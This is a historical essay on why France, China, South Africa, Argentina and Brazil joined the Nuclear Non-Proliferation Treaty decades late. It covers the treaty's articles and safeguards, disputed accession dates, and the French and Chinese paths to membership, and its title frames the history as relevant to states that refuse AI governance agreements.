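# Why France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil Joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Late, and What It Suggests About AI Holdouts

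## What the treaty asked for and who stayed outside

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, most of the world's governments have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while five others may keep theirs but have promised not to spread them. The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. Nearly every country belongs to it today, but several of the most important ones refused at first. France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out for more than twenty years, then joined between July 1991 and September 1998. Their change of course is newly relevant now that the states leading in artificial intelligence (AI) have turned down agreements meant to govern it.

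The United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting as joint chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a confidential note from the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs to its embassies, traces the text through its stages. Each superpower tabled its own draft in 1965. Talks then stalled for a year over whether Washington might share control of nuclear weapons with its European allies, above all West Germany, until the Americans gave up the idea in late 1966. By August 1967 the two had a common draft, with the article on inspections left blank. In January 1968 they filled in that article and presented the other countries with a finished text. France had a seat on the committee but never took it. Beijing had no seat, since the government in Taipei still represented China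 at the United Nations.

### What members promise

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles and two classes of member. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states get them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to accept such a transfer, build nuclear weapons or seek help in building them.

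Both promises also cover "other nuclear explosive devices". Brazil and India protested strongly in Geneva against this phrase, which ruled out the then-respectable idea that a country might dig canals or harbours with its own nuclear explosives. They got Article V instead, under which the nuclear-weapon states would share the benefits of such explosions and charge as little as possible.

Article IV sets out what states get in return for giving up the bomb. Every member keeps the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members with the technology agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, though in practice it concerns the members with nuclear weapons. The article sets no deadline and provides no way to check compliance.

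Leaving the treaty is fairly easy. Under Article X a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but it decides for itself whether they meet that standard. The same article set an initial term of twenty-five years, and in May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

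### The line of 1 January 1967

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. The five countries that meet this definition are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France (which first tested in February 1960) and China (which first tested in October 1964).

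A country's class therefore depends on whether it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, not on what it owns when it joins. France and China could join as nuclear-weapon states at any time, keep all their warheads, and promise little more than not to spread weapons and to negotiate on disarmament. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil could join only without weapons, so South Africa had to give up the ones it had secretly built. India exploded its first device in 1974, seven years after the cutoff, so it too can join only by disarming. Even a country with a finished bomb would have counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state if it had not tested one by the end of 1966, because the definition requires an explosion.

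In principle, members could amend the treaty to recognise a sixth nuclear-weapon state, but any of the existing five could block the change. Article VIII requires approval by a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member with a seat on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. China, itself a latecomer to the treaty, shows no sign of wanting a sixth. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (April 2026) calls on states still outside to join as non-nuclear-weapon states as soon as possible and to open all their nuclear facilities to the IAEA.

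### Who gets inspected

Article III requires safeguards only for non-nuclear-weapon states. Each must conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept its safeguards, which are meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, where it keeps the material, and what goes in and out of each plant. Inspectors then visit to count, weigh and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind so that they would notice if someone moved material between visits. A state that joins late must start negotiating its agreement no later than the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months.

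Outside the treaty, safeguards usually come with a sale. A supplier sells a reactor on condition that the IAEA may inspect it and its fuel. The buyer can then run that reactor under inspection and later run a plant of its own that no foreigner inspects. Article III closes this gap for members by applying safeguards to all source material (such as natural uranium) and all special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in every peaceful nuclear activity in the country. These are usually called full-scope safeguards.

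South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had each accepted inspections of imported equipment but kept inspectors out of their home-built enrichment plants. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same process can make reactor fuel or, carried further, the core of a bomb. Joining the treaty meant letting inspectors into the plants these governments had built to avoid relying on other countries.

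Article III does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept these safeguards. The exemption has some logic, because inspectors check that civil material does not end up in weapons, and a state that is allowed nuclear weapons breaks no promise by using the material to make them. But the exemption also spares the commercial nuclear industries of five countries the cost and intrusion that their competitors must accept. In August 1967, Sweden proposed that all states, with or without nuclear weapons, accept the same safeguards. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Americans and the Soviets responded by asking the committee not to discuss the matter.

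Washington and London offered to let inspectors into their own plants, except those that served national defence. China later did something similar. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China placed civilian facilities under safeguards voluntarily, and dates the agreement to September 1988, three and a half years before China joined the NPT. A government gives up little by making such an offer, because it chooses which plants to list.

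One duty in Article III applies to both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. No member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. For an exporter such as France, this was the part of the article with practical consequences.

### How and when the five came in

A government usually joins a treaty in two steps. It signs to accept the text and signal that it means to join, then ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, to take on the legal obligation. Years can pass between the two. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists Egypt as signing on the first day, in July 1968, and ratifying in February 1981. States could sign the treaty only until it came into force in March 1970. Since then, a state can only accede, which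 combines both steps in one document and takes effect on the day the state hands it over. None of the five had signed, so all of them joined by accession.

The documents go to the treaty's depositaries, the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, which keep its records. Some states deliver to one capital and others to several on different days, so reference works disagree about dates. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993) records that France deposited its document in London on 3 August 1992, and the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) describes a ceremony in Washington on the same day. The Briefing Book gives 2 August, probably from a delivery in Moscow.

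China deposited its accession in London on 9 March 1992 and in Washington on 17 March. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), a status list that covers only deposits in Washington, gives the later date. Argentina deposited its accession in Washington on 10 February 1995 and in London a week later. The dates for South Africa and Brazil are undisputed. The table follows the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which gives the earlier date for China and Argentina and 3 August for France.

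| State | Acceded | Class | Held at entry | Full years outside, from July 1968 | Main stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 10 July 1991 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Arsenal taken apart in 1990–91; highly enriched uranium and enrichment plant | 23 | Inspectors might learn its uranium technology |
| China | 9 March 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear arsenal | 23 | Served a US–Soviet monopoly |
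| France | 3 August 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear arsenal | 24 | Fixed monopolies in place without disarming anyone |
| Argentina | 10 February 1995 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | No weapons; enrichment plant | 26 | Disarmed only the unarmed |
| Brazil | 18 September 1998 | Non-nuclear-weapon state | No weapons; enrichment plant | 30 | Froze world power; banned peaceful explosions |

### The shared complaint

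The objections in the last column are all versions of one complaint, that the NPT turned nuclear inequality into law. Before 1968 a few states had the bomb, but no general rule entitled them to it or denied it to the rest. The treaty permitted five countries to have nuclear weapons, prohibited all others from having them, required inspections only of the second group, and set a qualifying date for the first group that no other country can now meet. The French ministry wrote in its note that the arrangement would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States".

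Argentine diplomats said the treaty would disarm the disarmed, and Brazilian diplomats said it would freeze the distribution of world power. Beijing attacked the monopoly of the two superpowers. It also noted that the Security Council resolution they were offering to protect states without nuclear weapons from nuclear threats seemed to be aimed mainly at China.

The UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, with 95 in favour, 4 against and 21 abstaining. France, Argentina, Brazil and India abstained, but the roll call printed by the IAEA lists South Africa in favour. The government in Taipei, which then held China's seat, also voted in favour. The vote did not reliably predict which states would join, since Israel and Pakistan voted yes and never joined.

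South African officials complained of unequal treatment, but their stated worry was more commercial. The country exported uranium and was developing its own way of enriching it, and officials feared that inspectors would take the method back to their own countries. This was still a complaint about inequality, and West Germany and Italy had made it during the treaty's drafting, when they warned that the nuclear powers, exempt from control themselves, might use the International Atomic Energy Agency for economic espionage.

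The charge has a good deal of merit. The prohibition in Article II is exact, took effect at once and is checked by inspectors, while Article VI is a promise to negotiate. India and Sweden had tried to make compliance with the treaty depend on progress in disarmament. The superpowers refused, arguing that this would make the talks fail. The states without nuclear weapons obtained the promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith, a term of twenty-five years instead of a permanent treaty, and a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working.

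Defenders of the treaty can accept all of this. Most countries in 1968 could not have built a bomb, and they gained from a rule that stopped their neighbours from building one, whatever the five nuclear powers did. France conceded this in its note, and added that it did not want the weapons to spread either. The disagreement is over whether an unequal rule that keeps the inequality from growing is better than no rule. A country without a nuclear programme gave up little by answering yes. Argentina and Brazil had much more to give up, since each had capable laboratories and a rival next door. France and China could hold out on principle at little risk, because they could still join later as recognised nuclear-weapon states.

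Joining did not settle the complaint for any of the five. In its accession document, reproduced in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, China maintained that preventing proliferation was "not an end in itself" and that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first. Argentina attached a declaration in 1995 about the "imbalance" between states that had renounced weapons and states that had not. No one rewrote the treaty's articles to meet the objection. The one change, the indefinite extension of May 1995, made the two classes of state permanent, and Brazil joined three years later. It accepted a more unequal treaty than the one it had rejected in 1968, so the terms cannot explain the timing.

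In late 2026 the treaty has 191 parties by the UN's count. According to Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), that count still includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, while India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. The 2026 Review Conference ended in May without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the deadlock this time was over Iran. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the divisions unresolved in November.

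## France: joining after already following the rules

France stayed outside the NPT for twenty-four years, but its governments said throughout that they were following the treaty's rules. This was an exaggeration at first, but it gradually became true as France tightened its controls on nuclear exports. When France joined in August 1992, it did not have to pass new laws, accept new inspections or change its nuclear arsenal.

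### A refusal and a promise

Apart from the unequal terms, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected in its note of 3 April 1968 mainly that the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated the treaty essentially between themselves, to consolidate the existing balance of power under their joint control. The ministry doubted that this balance could guarantee peace. It argued that only nuclear disarmament could do that, and that only countries with nuclear weapons could agree to it. It accepted that other governments were free to sign, since their own defence was at stake, provided that the treaty had no consequences for France.

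The ministry also paid much attention to West Germany. Moscow openly wanted the treaty chiefly to make Bonn renounce the bomb for good, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had said that West Germany would sign "whether it liked it or not". France stood to gain from this as much as anyone. Washington seems to have concluded that French opposition was partly a pose, since Paris could denounce the treaty and still benefit from having a non-nuclear neighbour. The historian Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, finds this unconvincing. President Charles de Gaulle often said that the West Germans could build a bomb if they decided to, treaty or no treaty. When Bonn began to accept the idea of signing, after a change of government in December 1966, de Gaulle saw it as a blow to his plans for a European defence independent of Washington. Soutou may well be right about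 de Gaulle's motives, but de Gaulle could have rejected the treaty on principle and still welcomed its effect on West Germany.

On 12 June 1968 Armand Bérard, France's representative at the United Nations, told the General Assembly that France would not sign the treaty but would from then on behave exactly like the states that did. He said the urgent task, getting rid of nuclear weapons, still lay ahead. France held this position until June 1991, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Cabanel, 1992), a senator's report on the bill to join the treaty.

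France's promise to behave like a party to the treaty was easy to make. For a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it meant little more than not helping other countries build the bomb and exporting nuclear material only under safeguards. France could also break the promise at any time without notifying anyone.

### Learning to control exports

The promise could mean much only if someone in Paris could stop a sale. De Gaulle had found this difficult well before 1968. On returning to power in June 1958, he ended nuclear talks with West Germany and Italy and ordered a halt to the help France had been giving Israel since 1956 with a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant. Soutou finds that officials, scientists and industry delayed carrying out the order on Israel, probably without telling the president everything, and seem to have largely ignored it for years.

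Sales became a bigger problem in the 1970s. France had set out to master the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to recovering plutonium from spent fuel, and after the 1973 oil shock it hoped nuclear exports would help pay for its oil. It sold power reactors to South Africa and Iran. It agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor and more than 50 kilograms of fuel a year, enriched to 93 per cent, the equivalent of four or five bombs. In 1976 it sold Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. The Iraqi contract provided for IAEA inspections, as the treaty would have required. An exporter could therefore follow the wording of Article III and still bring a customer close to a weapon.

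The government set up two bodies to deal with such cases. On 29 May 1975 the prime minister created a small interministerial group, under the foreign minister, to examine every planned export of a large nuclear plant or of sensitive equipment. The group did not prevent the Pakistani contract. That deal and the South African one drew unwelcome attention abroad, and in September 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing created a Council on External Nuclear Policy, which he chaired and which included the ministers for foreign affairs, defence, finance, industry, research and foreign trade. Domestic politics also played a part, because Jacques Chirac, the Gaullist prime minister, had in practice negotiated the disputed contracts, and Giscard took back control of nuclear policy after replacing him that summer. Soutou credits the council with bringing the Foreign Ministry's more cautious views to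 the top of the government for the first time.

The results were mixed. In October 1976 the council turned down an Iranian request for a reprocessing plant like the one France was supplying to Pakistan. In April 1977 the government published a notice to exporters with the procedures for sensitive goods and a list of products needing special care. In 1978 France stopped delivering equipment for the Pakistani plant because Pakistan would not accept a redesign to keep the plant from producing weapons-grade plutonium. France had apparently already handed over the plans. France went ahead with deliveries to Iraq, and work on the reactor there ended only when Israel bombed it in 1981.

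In December 1974, Giscard agreed to join secret talks among the main nuclear suppliers, including the Soviet Union, so that competition for contracts would not help to spread the bomb. The suppliers met in London and wrote guidelines, which France adopted in 1978. These required suppliers to make buyers promise peaceful use and place the goods under IAEA safeguards. France was now doing more or less everything that Article III requires of an exporter. In Soutou's terms, it had gone from respecting the spirit of the treaty to respecting its letter.

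French thinking about proliferation had also changed. De Gaulle had thought that more nuclear powers would mean less domination by the two largest. The Foreign Ministry's planning staff argued instead, in a note of September 1976, that new nuclear states would hardly affect the superpowers but would reduce the relative importance of a middle-sized power such as France. From then on France had a selfish reason to want the treaty to succeed, but it waited another sixteen years to join.

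### The condition France would not set

Throughout this period, France refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale. The London guidelines covered only what a supplier sold, and the United States also wanted them to cover plants the buyer had built itself.

French officials gave several reasons for refusing. They warned that buyers who found the terms too harsh might build their own uninspected enrichment and reprocessing plants, or turn to one another or to China for supplies. Giscard argued at the London economic summit of May 1977 that governments would get around a general ban if it went against their economic needs, and France preferred to judge each sale separately. Soutou found that officials also saw the American proposal as a possible pretext for holding back France's nuclear industry, which by then could offer customers every stage of the fuel cycle.

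France's worry about driving buyers away was reasonable, but it also served France's interest in selling plants. France was not breaking its 1968 promise, though, because some exporters inside the treaty did not demand full-scope safeguards either. Article III could be read as requiring safeguards only on the material supplied.

### From observer to member

France moved closer to the treaty in 1990. At its suggestion, the European Community's leaders adopted a declaration on non-proliferation at their Dublin summit in June, and France contributed to a similar text at the G7 summit in Houston. In August it sent an observer to the treaty's Fourth Review Conference in Geneva. The government later described joining as the logical next step after these efforts, in a reply to a member of parliament published in the Assemblée nationale's *Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*. But also in 1990,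 President François Mitterrand made a political commitment to supply a reactor to Pakistan, which was outside the treaty.

By the following spring France was ready to demand full-scope safeguards but had not decided when to join the treaty. This comes from a British record of a conversation with a French official on 8 May 1991, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023). The French were worried about their existing commitments, namely renewable fuel contracts with India and the agreement in principle with Pakistan. They were considering either joining the treaty immediately or putting off the decision until 1994.

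Less than four weeks later, on 3 June, Mitterrand announced the decision to join as part of a much broader plan for arms control and disarmament. The text, which the United Nations circulated as *Plan de maîtrise des armements et de désarmement* (1991), called for the elimination of chemical weapons, a way to verify the ban on biological weapons, wider controls on missile technology, and a UN register of arms sales. Its one sentence on the treaty stated that France, which "already applies" all its provisions, had decided in principle to sign and hoped every state would join.

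France then adopted a new export rule. It accepted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply at the London G7 summit in July and formally announced the policy on 24 September. Britain adopted the same policy that day, according to a minister's written answer to the House of Commons in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 October 1991 vol 196 cc294-5W* (1991). Britain was already a party to the treaty, so France did not have to accept the rule to join. Belgium and the Netherlands had also adopted it by 11 October, according to a record of a suppliers' meeting in NonPro Archive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), and Germany was proposing to add it to the suppliers' common guidelines.

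In January 1992, foreign minister Roland Dumas put the case for joining to parliament in *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération*. He explained that France had stayed out in 1968 partly because the treaty came from a committee on which France did not sit, but he did not mention that France had left its seat empty. The main argument for the bill was that joining would change little. France would need no new rules on nuclear exports and would face no extra constraints or inspections. The Senate's foreign affairs committee approved the bill on 15 April, and France acceded on 3 August 1992.

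### What changed and what did not

The clearest practical change was that French companies could no longer sign new contracts for sensitive nuclear goods with a country that kept any of its plants closed to the IAEA. Cabanel names India, Pakistan, Israel, Algeria and Cuba among the countries this excluded. Contracts already signed were exempt, which presumably protected the fuel deal with India for a time. The government also reserved the right to approve exceptional exports, case by case, when an existing plant needed them for safety.

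In at least one case, France lost a possible sale because of the rule. French officials told the British that they would not discuss the promised reactor further with Pakistan unless it joined the treaty and accepted full-scope safeguards, and that Mitterrand's commitment had never become a formal agreement. NonPro Archive's *Pages 256-257 from FCO 177-540* (2023), which summarises the conversation, also mentions French concern about proliferation and the wider political relationship, so the export rule may not have been the only obstacle.

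Joining the treaty left France's arsenal untouched. Article VI now required France to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but Mitterrand's plan repeated the conditions he had set in 1983 for taking part. The two superpowers would first have to narrow the gap between their arsenals and everyone else's, the competition in anti-missile, anti-submarine and anti-satellite weapons would have to stop, and the imbalance in conventional forces in Europe would have to shrink. France did cut its warheads by 15 per cent between 1991 and 1995, according to de Villepin's *Rapport d'information sur la prolifération nucléaire* (1995), but it did so unilaterally.

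Joining the treaty also did not oblige France to stop testing. The preamble refers to the hope of ending all nuclear tests, but it is not binding in the way the articles are, and the United States and the Soviet Union had kept testing underground as members. Dumas told parliament in January 1992 that France would keep carrying out the minimum number of tests it needed.

Ten weeks later Mitterrand suspended nuclear tests. Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy announced the moratorium on 8 April 1992, six months after a similar Soviet announcement, and presented it as a way to encourage other countries to stop testing. *Les premières décisions françaises* (2026), published by the French atomic energy commission (CEA), links the new attitude to testing with the coming accession. The two were certainly connected politically, since Mexico and other non-aligned countries had warned at the 1990 Review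 Conference that they would tie the treaty's extension to a test ban. But the moratorium was a separate decision. Cabanel, who supported accession, complained that it had bypassed the usual channels and given away a bargaining position. Opponents suspected Mitterrand of courting environmentalist voters.

Events in 1995 confirmed that nuclear testing and treaty membership were separate matters. That June, a month after the members had made the treaty permanent, the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of eight tests. The decision caused outrage in the Pacific and among France's allies, but it did not breach the treaty.

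Cabanel concluded that joining was an "essentially political" act. Yost's *Nuclear Debates in France* (1994) described accession as a notable change in French diplomacy but not in what France did, and the full-scope export rule as a "substantial change" in practice. Cabanel treated the rule as a consequence of accession, but the British record suggests that France had settled on it before deciding when to join. Accession did make France's commitment "legally binding", as the US Department of State noted when it welcomed the news. Since 1992, a French government that exported uranium without safeguards would be breaking a treaty, not just going back on what it had said in a speech.

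### Why 1991

Even if joining required little of France, that does not explain why it joined when it did. France had followed the treaty's export rules closely since 1978 and could have joined then on much the same terms. Following the rules from outside may have made it easier to wait, since France already had most of the benefits of a working treaty and a reputation for respecting it.

The end of the Cold War removed France's main objection to the treaty but did not make joining urgent. De Villepin, who chaired the Senate's foreign affairs committee, traced France's original reluctance to its refusal of a joint US–Soviet "condominium" and its wish for a free hand over its own nuclear force. By 1991 little of that condominium remained. Yet eighteen months after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, French officials were still considering a delay until 1994.

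The Gulf War, which ended in February 1991, made joining more urgent. Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite belonging to the treaty since 1969, and the CEA (2026) describes the inspections that followed the war as a turning point. France had particular reason to feel uncomfortable because it had sold Iraq its reactor. Dumas cited the war among the reasons for joining. But the Iraqi case is an odd argument for signing the treaty, because it showed that signing might do little to stop a weapons programme. It was a much better argument for stricter inspections and export rules, and France was already prepared to tighten its export rules before inspectors had uncovered the full extent of the Iraqi programme.

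The timing fits best with Mitterrand's wish to help shape the arms-control agenda after the war. On 29 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush proposed a plan limited to the Middle East, and five days later Mitterrand released one that covered the whole world. *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that French officials called the American proposal too narrow and thought it favoured Israel. It also quotes Claire Tréan of *Le Monde* as writing that joining would impose no new constraint on France but should make its language on disarmament more credible.

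Mitterrand also wanted the UN Security Council, where France has a permanent seat and a veto, to oversee the new rules. Under his plan, the Council would endorse and, where necessary, harmonise policies on disarmament and non-proliferation, and its permanent members were to set an example. He could hardly press this while France and China were the only permanent members outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the G7 summit in July, he opposed a working group on arms sales and proliferation, arguing that the G7 was not meant to run the world and that the work belonged to the UN.

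France was also under pressure within Europe. The other eleven members of the European Community had all joined the treaty, most recently Spain in 1987. The British record of May 1991 mentions French concern about being isolated as the Community moved towards a common foreign and security policy, and Dumas gave that policy as one of the reasons for accession. This could explain why France felt it had to join at some point in the early 1990s, but competition with Bush's plan better explains why it announced its decision that particular week.

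Only parties to the treaty would have a say in 1995 on extending it, which may be why French officials thought of 1994 as the latest date for a decision. On joining, France promised to work for an indefinite extension, and it lobbied hard for one. De Villepin openly said this was because France's privileged status as a nuclear power depended on there being few others. In 1968 the Foreign Ministry had objected to the treaty because it would consolidate a nuclear monopoly, but France now had a place in that monopoly and joined in time to help make it permanent.

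## China: the last recognised nuclear power to join

China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to agree to join the NPT, though it finished the formalities five months before France did. China had to give up as little as France did to join, but France had brought its exports into line with the treaty long before it joined, and China had not. In the early 1980s it had given Pakistan a basic bomb design and highly enriched uranium. In the spring of 1991, while the leadership was still weighing membership, American newspapers revealed that China was building a reactor in the Algerian desert that the IAEA knew nothing about.

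### Outside on principle

The treaty was written three years before Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, Sha (2016), who led China's delegation at the 1995 conference on extending the treaty, remembered Beijing's reasoning as "Why should we join?", since China had no hand in writing the text. He also recalled that China had lived for decades under the threat of nuclear attack, from the United States during the Korean War and the crises of the 1950s, and later from the Soviet Union. The treaty did nothing about this, because it did not commit the nuclear powers to refrain from using their weapons first. China had made that promise itself after its first test in 1964.

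Beijing was also not convinced that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad. *China and Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Nanthasakulkarn, 2010) traces this to a belief, dating from the 1950s, that any sovereign state may arm itself as it sees fit for its own defence. Premier Zhou Enlai argued that China had to build nuclear weapons because other countries were building them. The same reasoning applied to every other country, and a few more nuclear states would weaken the dominance of the two superpowers, much as de Gaulle had thought. In the 1970s China criticised the treaty as a conspiracy by Washington and Moscow to keep the bomb from others, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, a retrospective by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

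China's help to Pakistan fitted this view, but its main motive was India. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, concluded from interviews with Chinese and American officials that China and Pakistan probably agreed to work together on nuclear weapons some time after 1974, the year of India's first test. A nuclear-armed Pakistan could hold India in check, so China would not have to choose between fighting for its ally and watching India dominate it. Chinese scientists also got to study the gas centrifuges at Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes more efficiently than the equipment China had used since the 1960s.

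China had other customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011) summarises a *Washington Post* article of May 1991 that listed sales of uranium to South Africa and Brazil, both of which were also refusing the treaty.

### Halfway in

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 1 January 1984 and pledged that year to put all its nuclear exports under safeguards. It was then negotiating a nuclear trade agreement with the United States, which the two governments concluded in 1985. The agreement went unused for more than twelve years because Congress doubted the pledge and attached conditions that no president in that time felt able to certify as met. The doubts were reasonable, since Medeiros finds that China kept helping Pakistan's bomb programme in the later 1980s, though on a smaller scale.

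China then joined several lesser agreements. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that it joined a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft in 1989 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed in February 1991. By May 1989 the official news agency, Xinhua, had reported that China abided by the principles of non-proliferation although it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France had taken the same position since 1968.

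A debate about membership began inside the government in late 1987 or early 1988. Officials working on arms control had noticed that China was opposing the treaty on ideological grounds even though it could join without giving anything up, because its existing pledges already covered most of what a nuclear-weapon state had to promise. In the spring of 1990 Zou Yunhua, a colonel and a leading arms-control specialist in the armed forces, published an article that acknowledged the treaty's defects but credited it with slowing the countries closest to a bomb. That August China, like France, sent observers to the treaty's Fourth Review Conference in Geneva, the first review conference China had attended.

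### The reactor in the desert

In early 1991 American satellites detected a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium, that China had been building in Algeria for three years. It was far from any city and had no power lines, and its cooling towers looked too large for the 10 to 15 megawatts that China and Algeria later declared. There were no plans for the IAEA to inspect it.

The Foreign Ministry first denied the reports, then issued a detailed defence on 30 April. It argued that China had no duty to ask for inspections because it had agreed in February 1983, before joining the IAEA, to supply the reactor. It added that Algeria had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. Two days later Algeria's ambassador in Washington announced that his country would accept safeguards once the reactor was complete.

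The ministry's argument was legalistic, because construction seems to have begun about four years after China's pledge on exports. The Americans had also been careless. Chinese officials had given Richard Kennedy, Washington's ambassador for non-proliferation, a copy of the contract in late 1988, but his office had failed to tell the rest of the government about it. Medeiros treats the affair as a mutual misunderstanding about how much China had promised.

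The story broke while Congress was debating China's most-favoured-nation status, which let Chinese goods into the United States at ordinary tariff rates and had to be renewed by the president every year. Renewal had been contentious since June 1989, when the Chinese army killed pro-democracy demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. Senator Joseph Biden called China a "rogue elephant" and wanted to link the tariffs to its weapons exports. On 11 July the House of Representatives voted 223 to 204 against renewal. It also voted 313 to 112 to make renewal in 1992 conditional on changes that included an end to exports of missile and nuclear technology to suspect countries. President Bush had threatened a veto.

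Meanwhile, Robert Kimmitt, an American undersecretary of state, raised the Algerian reactor in Beijing in early May. A Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that external pressure would not change China's policies. Reginald Bartholomew, the undersecretary for international security, visited on 17 and 18 June, and getting China into the treaty was a major aim of his trip. Mitterrand had announced on 3 June, without warning Beijing, that France would join. Chinese officials told Bartholomew that they were "seriously considering" doing the same, which Medeiros reads as diplomatic code for an imminent decision.

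On 10 August Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided in principle to sign the treaty. Kaifu was the first head of government from a major industrial democracy to visit China since the killings of 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*, Li presented the decision as a step towards destroying all nuclear weapons but did not explain how signing would help achieve that, and a spokesman said China would attach no conditions.

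### From announcement to accession

Approval took longer than the government may have expected. On 25 October the vice foreign minister, Liu Huaqiu, put the case to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which approves treaties between the legislature's annual sessions. He told members that the treaty had weak points but served peace. The committee ended its session on 31 October without approving it. At the time, the press was reporting that China had sold Iran a calutron, a device that can enrich uranium by a method Iraq had used in its secret weapons programme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the outcome in one place as a failure to ratify and in another as a vote against. A postponement seems more likely, since the committee hardly ever rejected government proposals and approved the treaty at its next session.

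In mid-November Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing, where officials told him that China would accede by March 1992. They would not promise to stop nuclear exports that they described as civilian. The committee approved accession on 29 December, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991) described the vote as a major step towards satisfying Western demands. Two days later China agreed to sell Pakistan a 300-megawatt power reactor. The IAEA would inspect the reactor but not Pakistan's enrichment plant, so the export rule that France had adopted in September would have blocked the sale.

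Foreign Minister Qian Qichen handed over the accession document in London on 9 March 1992, at a meeting with the British prime minister, John Major. He repeated wording Chinese officials had used since the 1980s, that China "does not advocate, encourage or engage in" the spread of nuclear weapons. The accompanying declaration called for the countries with the largest arsenals to disarm first. Sha describes the declaration as a statement of reservations, but this call was an opinion about disarmament, and the treaty required so little of China that it needed no exemption.

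### What moved Beijing

Chinese officials had been debating the treaty internally for more than three years when Li Peng spoke to Kaifu. An explanation therefore has to cover both why they came to support it and why they announced the decision in August 1991.

The best evidence on why China joined comes from Chinese officials and experts Medeiros interviewed in Beijing in 2000 and 2001. They pointed to changes abroad that had weakened China's objections. Beijing had long complained that the superpowers were restraining everyone else while building up their own arsenals. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and by 1990 they were close to a treaty to cut their long-range weapons. This did much to persuade the Chinese military. Over the same years Vietnam, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and other developing countries had joined the treaty,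 so China could hardly keep denouncing it on their behalf. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, judged that these two changes were necessary for China to join and possibly sufficient.

Zou had made both points in her 1990 article, before the Algerian affair gave anyone a reason to find excuses. This makes it less likely that officials came up with them ten years later to show that China had acted on principle. A greater difficulty with this account is that the superpowers had not met China's demands. On 25 July 1991, two weeks before the announcement, the Foreign Ministry was still calling on them to take the lead and cut their arsenals drastically. The following January it declared that China would join in nuclear disarmament only when the United States and Russia had come down to China's level. Progress in arms control gave Beijing a respectable reason to drop an increasingly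 awkward objection, but Beijing kept the underlying demand.

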